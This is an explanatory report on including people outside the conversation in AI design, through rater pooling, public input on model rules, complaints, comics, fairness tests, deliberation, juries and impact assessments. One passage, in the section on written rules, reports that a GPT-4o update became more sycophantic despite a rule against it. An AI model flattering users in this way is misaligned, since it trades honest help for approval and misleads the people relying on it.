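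Under some simplifying assumptions, Wojtowicz and colleagues show that training on pooled answers has the same effect on people's welfare as picking a rater at random for each prompt and following that rater's choice. In the sisters' quarrel, if there were two raters and both ignored the sister, the model would give the one-sided reply 73% of the time. If the sister joined them as a third rater, this would fall to about 49%. On average, the user would lose about 0.24 points from her taking part, and she would avoid losing about 1.2.

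The researchers also applied the measure to real data, including 2,387 people's choices between chatbot replies. When they simulated ordinary pooled training, some of these people ended up worse off than if the model had chosen between replies at random. They could prevent this by limiting how badly the model may serve any one person. The limit lowered average welfare, mainly because of a small number of people whose preferences conflicted with the rest.

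In these calculations, both n and m were people who had given ratings. The formula doesn't require m to be a rater, so a developer could in principle work out how users' feedback affects people outside the pool. But the developer would have to ask those people what they prefer, and would need many answers from each person. In data on kidney allocation, with about 480 comparisons per person, estimates of Γ from two halves of the data correlated at 0.90. In data on food donations, with 45 comparisons per person, the correlation was only 0.46.

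### Asking the public about rules and replies

Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked members of the public, as well as their usual raters, how their models should behave. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's work with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, in which the public helped to choose the principles for a language model. During training, an AI compares replies according to these written principles, so people do not have to rate each reply.

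Asking people about principles may serve third parties better than asking them about replies, because someone who considers the principle "take account of people outside the conversation" has no personal dispute to win. But it is easy to support such a principle without knowing its drawbacks in a particular case. The exercise included only people in the United States, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found no other step towards public participation in this type of training.

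OpenAI has asked people to judge replies instead. The company publishes a description of how its models should behave, called the Model Spec, and its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a later exercise in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four replies to each prompt according to their own preferences, and explained their choices.

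OpenAI then had a model rank the same replies by the Model Spec, and the model's rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. The disagreements mostly concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned some of these disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. After an internal review, it adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest.

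OpenAI acknowledges that participants gave their individual preferences on particular prompts and did not necessarily consider wider effects on society, such as large-scale political persuasion. They might judge a request for erotica, for example, without thinking about children's safety. OpenAI's staff raised these considerations during the review, so employees rather than the public decided how much the possible effects on other people should count.

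OpenAI describes the participants by country, age, gender, race, education and use of AI, but doesn't say whether a chatbot's answers had ever affected them. A bystander may well judge a user's quarrel more fairly than the user would, but still has to guess how the other person feels.

In January 2026, the company published *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a dataset that could make such guesses easier to examine. It pairs contested prompts with written criteria that show why people preferred one reply to another. Scores based on these criteria predicted rankings that the researchers had set aside for testing. If many people wrote that a reply should consider the absent person, developers would have some evidence that λ is above zero, and if nobody did, developers could ask about the absent person next.

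Public input can also favour less protection. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wanted from AI and found that some asked for guardrails while others rejected them. Truthfulness was the only value that at least a quarter of respondents requested. Such exercises can show how widespread a view is, but a majority that faces little risk may vote to remove a rule that a few people need.

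### Complaints and appeals

Unlike a rating, a complaint can come from someone who isn't a user. A claimant can appeal against a refusal, and a motorist can dispute a parking fine. But people complain only if they know something has affected them, can find out where to complain, and have the time and confidence to do it. Amsterdam's appeals website, for example, doesn't alert pedestrians who appear in the background of a photograph.

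Developers design most feedback tools for users. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) worked with eBay to study the tools in 32 AI products. Common problems included unclear wording and buttons that were hard to find. The researchers designed a better tool and tested it with 13 people who buy or sell on eBay. The researchers reasonably expect users' feedback to be more representative than trained raters' feedback, but it can represent only people who see the output. For example, a shop owner may never learn that an AI assistant keeps telling customers the shop has closed.

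Complaints can also mislead about which group is harmed most. For example, a benefits model might wrongly delay 100 claims by people who have an adviser and 300 by people who apply alone. If 60% of those with an adviser discover the mistake and half of these complain, the office receives 30 complaints from them. If 20% of those who apply alone discover it and a quarter of these complain, it receives 15. An office that went by the number of complaints would deal with the smaller problem first. Amsterdam's reports of stray rubbish similarly over-represent affluent neighbourhoods.

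Parents in the child-protection workshops pointed out that fear can also keep people silent. A claimant may not want to annoy the office that pays their rent. A fall in complaints may therefore mean that a system has improved or that people have given up on it.

Appeals give only a rough idea of how often a system is wrong. Suppose an office refuses 2,000 claims, 100 people appeal and 30 of them win. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the number of wrongful refusals could be anywhere from 30 to 1,930, because nobody has examined the other 1,900 refusals. The upper figure is implausible, but an error rate of 10% or 20% would be consistent with these results.

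The office could learn much more by checking a random sample of refusals. If it examined 200 and found 20 mistakes, it could estimate the error rate at 10%, give or take about 4 percentage points. The sample would include people who never complained, though the check would miss mistakes that don't show in the file.

Complaints are much better at revealing that a fault exists than at showing how common it is. One claimant who explains how the model misread her irregular earnings may save the office months of searching. The office should look into the complaint even if it is the only one, and should not assume that a problem without complaints is rare.

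### Whether written rules already protect third parties

A developer could object that this exaggerates the power of feedback, because written rules also guide modern systems. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Anthropic has a similar document for its model Claude and calls it a constitution. Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026) reports that the January 2026 version includes safety and ethics among its core priorities, and that Anthropic uses it directly in training, including to rank responses.

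This objection is serious because when an AI ranks replies by written principles, the weight given to third parties does not depend on how much a rater happens to think of them. A rule against helping users track down private individuals can hold even if every user would find the help convenient. It can also protect people no researcher could safely find and interview. Coyne notes that early studies found AI rankings worked about as well as human ones or better, at much lower cost, so developers have good reason to use them.

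A rule protects people only if training gives it enough weight. OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update, but the model became more sycophantic anyway. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy and treat it as a reason to block a release. Those tests make the rule much more useful because the company no longer has to rely on users to object to flattery they enjoy.

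Rules also work better for harms that are easy to recognise. A request for someone's home address is easy to spot. But in a family quarrel, the AI hears only one side and may not be able to tell whether the user is describing cruelty or a reasonable complaint. A rule to "be fair to people who are not present" doesn't settle how far the AI should question the user's story. Someone leaving an abusive partner could be badly hurt by a reply that keeps asking how the partner feels. OpenAI acknowledges that the Model Spec leaves room for interpretation, and found that different models can interpret it differently.

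Finally, the people who write a rule may misjudge what others want from it. Participants in the child-welfare research, for example, saw openness about risk scores as a threat. A chatbot developer could similarly require its model to urge every user to contact the other person and make peace. Some of these people would be glad to hear from the user, while others would want to be left alone. The developer couldn't learn from the rule or from users' ratings how many there are of each.

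## Ways of including indirect stakeholders and what each achieves

Developers can't learn what absent people want from ratings or written rules, so somebody has to ask them. The best way to ask depends on the problem, because a method can do a lot about one problem and nothing about others. Designers may lack facts that affected people know (information loss), or settle trade-offs by the preferences of those who gain (weighting loss). They may also be denying people a say they are entitled to (loss of standing).

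### Comics about a housing algorithm

One county in the United States has far fewer homes to offer than it has homeless people, and it uses an algorithm to decide who joins which waiting list. The algorithm uses government records to estimate how likely it is that, over the next 12 months, an applicant who stays homeless will visit an emergency room more than four times, enter hospital for mental health treatment at public expense, or go to jail. It turns the result into a score from 1 to 10. The applicants are indirect stakeholders because the algorithm's users are county workers.

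Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, asked people about this system through comicboarding, a method that uses unfinished comic strips to prompt ideas. The researchers read the county's technical reports and drew eight short comics, each about one stage of the design, such as the choice of data or of what to predict. Each comic stopped at a blank panel with an open question. After answering, participants saw what some others had said, and then a last panel showing what the county had done.

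The format suits people who read poorly, and a fictional applicant let participants discuss homelessness without talking about themselves. The researchers met participants one at a time, because applicants might not speak freely in front of county workers, and shared anonymised answers between the groups. They spoke to 12 people who were or had been homeless, five staff of non-profit services and four county workers. Sessions lasted 108 minutes on average, and each participant received $60.

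The participants found specific faults in the algorithm, although county staff had doubted that people without technical training could say anything useful about it. Hospital visits can be a misleading sign of someone's health. Some people go to the emergency room to get out of the cold. Others stop going because they have moved into a tent, and a county worker thought their health was probably worse than when they went every week. One man in pain had left a hospital after staff searched him three times. Records can also be missing or wrong, because free clinics may not keep any, people fleeing a violent partner may give false details, and people who have just become homeless have little history for the algorithm to find. A data scientist could check several of these points, for instance by looking at what happened to applicants whose hospital visits suddenly stopped.

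Participants also questioned the purpose of the score. A service provider suspected that hospital stays and jail bookings measured costs to institutions more than harm to people. Others wanted the county to put its effort into preventing homelessness, or to use the same records to tell people what help they could get. The researchers showed the comic about the system's overall purpose last, when participants understood the system well enough to challenge that purpose.

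The study therefore did a great deal to reduce information loss, although nobody has compared the comics with ordinary interviews. It did little to address weighting. Participants disagreed about whether the algorithm should take race into account, and 12 people are too few to show what most homeless people in the county would prefer. The study also gave nobody a say in the decision. The county had already used the algorithm for more than two years, and Kuo and colleagues report no change to it resulting from their work. Some service providers contacted the county afterwards, and one participant planned to send in new medical documents to improve her chances.

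The researchers found homeless participants through county workers and service providers, so they probably missed people who avoid services altogether. Participants said the algorithm overlooked these same people.

### Affected people's own tests of fairness

Experts usually check whether a model is fair by choosing a standard measure and applying it to a legally protected characteristic such as sex. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) let 18 people without AI training write their own tests for a model that rates loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. Participants first explained what fairness meant to them, then learned about eight standard measures and used a purpose-built tool to turn their ideas into calculations. When the tool could not handle an idea, the researchers wrote the code on the spot.

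One participant wanted the model to treat unskilled workers fairly, and chose a measure known as equal opportunity:

P(rated good | truly good, unskilled job) = P(rated good | truly good, other job)

The fairness test requires that creditworthy people have the same chance of a good rating whatever their job. If the model gives good ratings to 75% of creditworthy unskilled workers and 85% of other creditworthy people, the gap is 10 percentage points. Participants set their own limits on how large a gap was acceptable, mostly between 0 and 20%, so they could disagree about whether the same model was fair.

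The 18 participants produced 47 criteria. Only 15 used a standard measure unchanged, and 13 of those applied it to characteristics that experts would not normally treat as protected. Another eight combined standard measures, six were new ways of comparing outcomes, and 18 concerned how the model used information, such as a rule that credit history must count most. An expert who tested only for sex and age would have missed most of what the participants cared about.

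Some of the criteria are hard to satisfy together. Nine participants wanted certain facts, such as sex, kept out of the model's training. Another participant wanted a person's rating to stay the same if their sex was changed, and also wanted women and men to receive good ratings equally often. A model trained without any information about sex meets the first of these two requirements automatically. It may still fail the second, for instance if the women in the data have shorter credit histories, and a bank that never records sex cannot check whether it does.

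A limit on acceptable unfairness shows more about how someone would settle a trade-off than most interview answers do, so this method partly addresses weighting loss as well as information loss. But the researchers did not ask the 18 participants to agree on one set of criteria, and no lender had promised to use the results. They used a well-known set of 1,000 German credit records and recruited through a university. Twelve participants had had a loan approved before, and people lenders repeatedly refuse might well have written different tests.

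### Police and community representatives in the same room

Groups with opposed interests can also discuss a system face to face. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-day discussion in Britain in which 15 police, 11 community representatives and four academics considered 13 uses of AI in policing, with a focus on racial bias. They worked in six mixed groups, which the organisers reshuffled for the afternoon. For each use, a group read a short information sheet and chose green (low risk), amber (only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks) or red (do not deploy). It then wrote down its reasons and conditions.

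All four groups that rated software for predicting who will reoffend chose red. They objected to the idea itself, though some participants thought it would be better to ask what might help a person not to reoffend. The researchers overstate the agreement when they say that participants rejected this use and two others outright. Some groups chose amber for the other two, which were predicting who will become a victim and advising whether to continue an investigation.

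All three groups that rated live facial recognition chose amber. Participants' conditions included using it only against serious crime, checking for bias in the list of wanted people, and being open about the results. In March 2026, after the workshop, Essex Police paused its use of the technology because a study it had commissioned found that the system performed differently for Black people.

Deliberation of this kind helps with information loss, because community representatives know how racial disparities arise and officers know how a tool would fit into their work. Its effect on weighting is harder to judge, because each group gave a single rating that doesn't show whether its police and community representatives agreed. At first, some community representatives needed encouragement to speak because they felt they lacked technical knowledge. Many of the police knew no more about AI but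 seemed to need less encouragement.

The community representatives were also proxies. Most had already worked with police institutions, and the organisers invited them through a national plan to reduce racial disparities in policing. Jorgensen and colleagues point out that this recruitment left out people who think cooperating with the police is the wrong strategy, and who might have opposed the tools instead of rating them. They also guard against participation washing more explicitly than most studies do, saying it would be misuse for a police force, vendor or policymaker to cite the workshop as support for a technology, or as evidence that communities have been consulted about one.

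### A survey and workshops in Amsterdam

A workshop can explore people's reasons but cannot show how many others share them. *Discussing AI and Ethics with Local Communities* (Fontes and Jansen, 2025) describes an attempt to do both in Amsterdam. An online survey about privacy and AI drew 331 complete responses, and 30 people took part in workshops in September 2023. The workshops were meant for groups that surveys tend to miss, particularly older residents and representatives of youth organisations. Workshop participants filled in the survey at the start and could change their answers during the discussion. They then worked out under what conditions, if any, they would accept air quality monitoring, digital identity in public transport and video surveillance.

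In the survey, 94–96% of respondents accepted air quality sensors in public spaces, while most rejected facial recognition and AI surveillance in residential areas. Workshop participants ruled out sensors in private or semi-private spaces whatever the benefit, the use of biometric data such as faces in any of the systems they discussed, and predictive systems for law enforcement. People also wanted to be able to opt out of surveillance without having to stay away from public places, which would be difficult to arrange for a camera car.

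These red lines conflict with the results of the British police workshop, where participants accepted facial recognition and crime mapping under certain conditions. The two exercises took place in different countries and used different questions, so the choice of participants may not explain the whole difference. But a city would adopt very different policies depending on which exercise it relied on.

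Residents whom a camera might film are indirect stakeholders, so Amsterdam did not need representatives to speak for all of them. A random sample of 331 would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a popular system from an unpopular one. However, people who complete an online survey about privacy may care about it more than their neighbours do, and a survey of residents leaves out commuters and tourists.

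The results did not bind the city. Fontes and Jansen cite evaluations that found Amsterdam often involved citizens late in policymaking, mainly to consult them or to legitimise its plans. A red line gives residents a say only if the city commits to respecting it.

### Citizens drawn by lot

A citizens' jury brings together a small group of randomly selected people, who hear evidence, question experts and discuss a policy before reaching a conclusion. The method comes from theories of deliberative democracy. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) contrasts these theories with approaches that add up people's rankings. Supporters of deliberation object that a ranking records what people think before they have learned about the subject, whereas jurors can change their minds as they hear evidence and discuss it.

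Random selection prevents organisers from inviting only people they know. It works well for systems that affect almost everyone to a similar degree, such as cameras in a city centre, but badly for systems that affect a few people a great deal. In the invented city where 2% of adults claim a benefit, a jury of 24 has about a 62% chance of including no claimants (0.98 to the power of 24). Such a jury could learn some of what it was missing by hearing claimants as witnesses, but people who risk nothing would still decide how much a wrongful delay matters.

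Organisers can reserve seats for affected people. If eight of the 24 seats went to claimants, the jury would certainly hear from them, but the other 16 members could outvote them. The jury would also no longer be representative of the city, which would weaken its claim to speak for everyone. Requiring a two-thirds majority of the claimants as well as of the whole jury would protect claimants better, but could lead to deadlock.

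A lottery gives every adult an equal chance of joining the jury, but in a city of 100,000 adults, only 24 are chosen. Whether everyone else has a say depends on what the city does with the verdict. If the city promises in advance to follow the verdict or put it to a council vote, the jury has some power on their behalf. If the verdict is only advice, the jury is a well-informed form of consultation.

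### From being consulted to deciding

Delgado and colleagues distinguish four degrees of participation. Applied to a model that selects benefit claims for checking, they might look like this:

- **Consult:** claimants say which of several versions they prefer.
- **Include:** claimants discuss those versions with staff and experts.
- **Collaborate:** claimants help to draw up the versions.
- **Own:** claimants decide how to run the process and what comes out of it, which could be no model at all.

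A review of 80 papers describing AI projects that had used participatory methods found that all 80 projects involved people in shaping the user interface. Only eight involved them in shaping the system's scope and purpose, and only eight let them influence the model itself, for example by choosing what information it used. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 projects. None allowed participants to rule out using AI.

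That last finding is partly a result of the search method. The search was for papers about designing AI, and a project whose participants decided against building it would probably not have produced one. The other figures are stronger evidence, because the search did not exclude projects that let people influence the model.

The researchers also interviewed 12 people who had worked on such projects. Many wanted to give participants more power but lacked time, money or support from managers. One pointed out that participants have their own lives and cannot make every decision. In another project, participants trained models to make decisions in their place, because nobody could vote a hundred times a day on where to send resources. Such a model is at least based on a participant's own choices, though the participant would need to be able to check and correct it.

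At least one later study consulted people before anyone had built the AI model. Hosseini, Azarbayjani and colleagues (2026), in *From Community Values to AI Design Constraints*, surveyed 30 residents of Los Angeles County about a proposed phone app that would estimate a home's wildfire risk from photographs, and seven of them also joined an online town hall. Their answers could still affect what data the app would collect. But the researchers themselves turned the answers into design requirements, and the participants were people who might use the app. A neighbour whose overgrown garden appears in a photograph would be an indirect stakeholder and might have other concerns.

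The police workshop allowed participants to reject a tool. Many of the tools were already in use, though Jorgensen and colleagues propose the method for when a police force is first considering one. Neither study gave participants power over the final decision, which stays with the organisation that builds or buys the system. Two studies cannot establish a trend, and only a new count like the one by Delgado and colleagues would show whether practice has changed. The clearest difference so far is that some researchers consult people earlier or allow them to say no.

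### When objections have stopped a project

People without formal power can sometimes stop a system by protesting. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, searched a public database of AI incidents and controversies for systems that organisations had abandoned. They found 91 such cases from 2016 to 2025 among 2,109 entries. Stakeholder feedback contributed to about half of these cases (48 by one of the researchers' counts and 45 by another). This feedback was often public backlash on social media from users or people whose data the system used, criticism from civil rights and privacy groups, or investigative journalism.

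In 85% of the 91 cases, organisations had already deployed the system before abandoning it, so people could already have been harmed. Organisations abandoned only 5% at the proposal stage and another 5% during a pilot.

The database depends on public reports, so it is bound to contain more cases of public protest than of quiet cancellation. Chappidi and Singh therefore also surveyed practitioners, who described 12 abandoned systems and five that they thought their organisations should have abandoned. Technical and practical difficulties in development played a part in 14 of these 17 cases, and stakeholder feedback in eight. However, "stakeholders" included employees, customers and experts as well as affected people, and most cases had several causes. Stanford researchers withdrew a language model called Alpaca after critics said it spread misinformation, but the university's spokesperson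 mentioned only the cost of keeping it running.

These cases show that objections can contribute to ending a project, but not how often they succeed, because nobody knows how many systems people objected to without success. Some victories were temporary or partial. Malta stopped a video surveillance programme, but years later appointed a new board to oversee it. HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, removed facial analysis from its product and kept the rest. Chappidi and Singh left out many cases in which an organisation had only changed a system or later brought it back.

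Protest seldom gives designers information early enough for them to use it. It gives some influence over the outcome, mainly to people who know about the system and can attract attention. Organisations have a financial reason to ask affected people before building a system, because withdrawing it later can be expensive.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

A legal duty to consult would not depend on an organisation's goodwill. The closest thing to such a duty in the European Union's AI Act is the fundamental rights impact assessment. Article 27 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires certain organisations to carry one out before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. These organisations include public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to assess people's credit or to price life and health insurance.

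The assessment must identify the categories of people the system is likely to affect and the specific risks to them. It must also explain how people will oversee the system and what the organisation will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints. An organisation can do all of this without speaking to anyone affected. The recitals suggest involving representatives of the affected groups, but recitals create no duties of their own.

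The EU has since amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to ECNL's *AI Omnibus*, an analysis by a civil society group, the main obligations for high-risk systems will now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives deadlines in 2027 and 2028. The International Association of Privacy Professionals' *Rewriting the rules of AI* lists "greater allowances" for fundamental rights impact assessments among the changes, which suggests a lighter duty rather than a new requirement to consult. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), by a network of digital rights groups, calls the amendments a rollback of safeguards before they have applied.

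Article 27 thus requires identifying affected people, but consulting them appears to remain optional. Article 26(11) requires organisations to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. This could help people who would otherwise never learn about the system, but it covers only the subjects of those decisions, so it would leave out a pedestrian in the background of a photograph.

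*Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021) proposed a more demanding procedure to a committee of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Project teams would analyse who has a stake, reflect on how their own backgrounds affect their view of the project, and choose an aim and a method for involving people. They would return to those people during the project and report on it. Affected people would also help judge how serious the possible harms were and plan how to reduce them. A benefits office could adopt these steps voluntarily, but Article 27 does not require most of them.

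### Comparing the methods

The table rates each method by how well it could work if organisers recruited the right people, which they did not manage in several of these studies.

| Method | Information loss | Weighting loss | Loss of standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comics about each stage of a design | Large reduction: reveals faults in data, predictions and use | Small: too few people to measure preferences | None, unless the owner agrees to act |
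| Affected people's own fairness tests | Moderate: reveals groups and comparisons that experts overlook | Some: shows each person's limits, but not how to combine them | None, unless the owner adopts the tests |
| Deliberation between opposed groups | Large: reveals doubts about purpose and conditions for use | Some: each side hears the other, but a joint rating can hide disagreement | Small, because the groups only advise |
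| Survey combined with workshops | Moderate: limited by the questions in the survey | Large, if the sample represents the people affected | Small, unless red lines are binding |
| Citizens' jury | Depends on the witnesses | Large for burdens that everyone shares, small for those of a minority | Some, if the authority promises to follow the verdict |
| Veto or ownership by affected people | Depends on what the members know | Depends on whether they represent the others | Large |
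| Public protest | Often too late for the design | Favours people who can attract attention | Some, but without any guarantee |
| Impact assessment without consultation | Small: relies on what staff already know | Small | None |

A team can combine methods to offset the weaknesses of each. A benefits office might first use comics to interview a dozen claimants and find faults in its model, then survey several hundred about the trade-offs those interviews revealed. A claimants' council with the power to reject the model could then use both sets of results to decide whether to accept it. This would cost far more than a study of caseworkers, and would make sense for a system that can stop people's payments but not for one that sorts the office's post.

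### What to report when a study cannot reach them

Some teams will have no realistic way to reach the people their system affects, but they can still tell readers what their results leave out.

A study's report should first describe who was absent, roughly how many people that is, and why. The reason matters because it suggests how the missing answers might differ. People who refused to take part may be more hostile to the system than those who agreed, whereas people who were never invited may have no view of it yet. Jorgensen and colleagues set a good example by reporting that their recruitment method had probably excluded opponents of cooperation with the police.

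The report should also separate the conclusions that depend on the absent people from those that do not. For example, a study of caseworkers can establish whether they understand a risk score, but not how many wrongful delays are acceptable.

Sometimes the team can calculate how much opposition would change its decision. In the earlier example, a system affects 20 users and 80 other people, and one user strongly opposes a feature. If designers drop any feature that at least 10% of those affected strongly oppose, nine objections among the 80 non-users would be enough to drop this one. The team could report that its decision to keep the feature holds only if fewer than about 11% of non-users strongly object. A reader who knows those people may be able to tell right away whether that is plausible.

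If the team used a proxy, it should say which one, what it asked, whether anyone has compared the proxy's answers with those of the people it replaced, and in which direction the answers are known to err, if any. Non-claimants in the American welfare experiment overestimated how willing claimants were to accept AI, so a narrow majority in favour among the general public would be poor evidence that claimants agree. Researchers should also disclose relevant experience of their own. Two members of the team that studied the housing algorithm disclosed that they had briefly been homeless, though never on the streets. Readers can take that into account without treating it as a substitute for the interviews.

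Finally, the conclusions should name the groups that took part. If only caseworkers answered, researchers should write that caseworkers accepted the error rate, not that "stakeholders" did.
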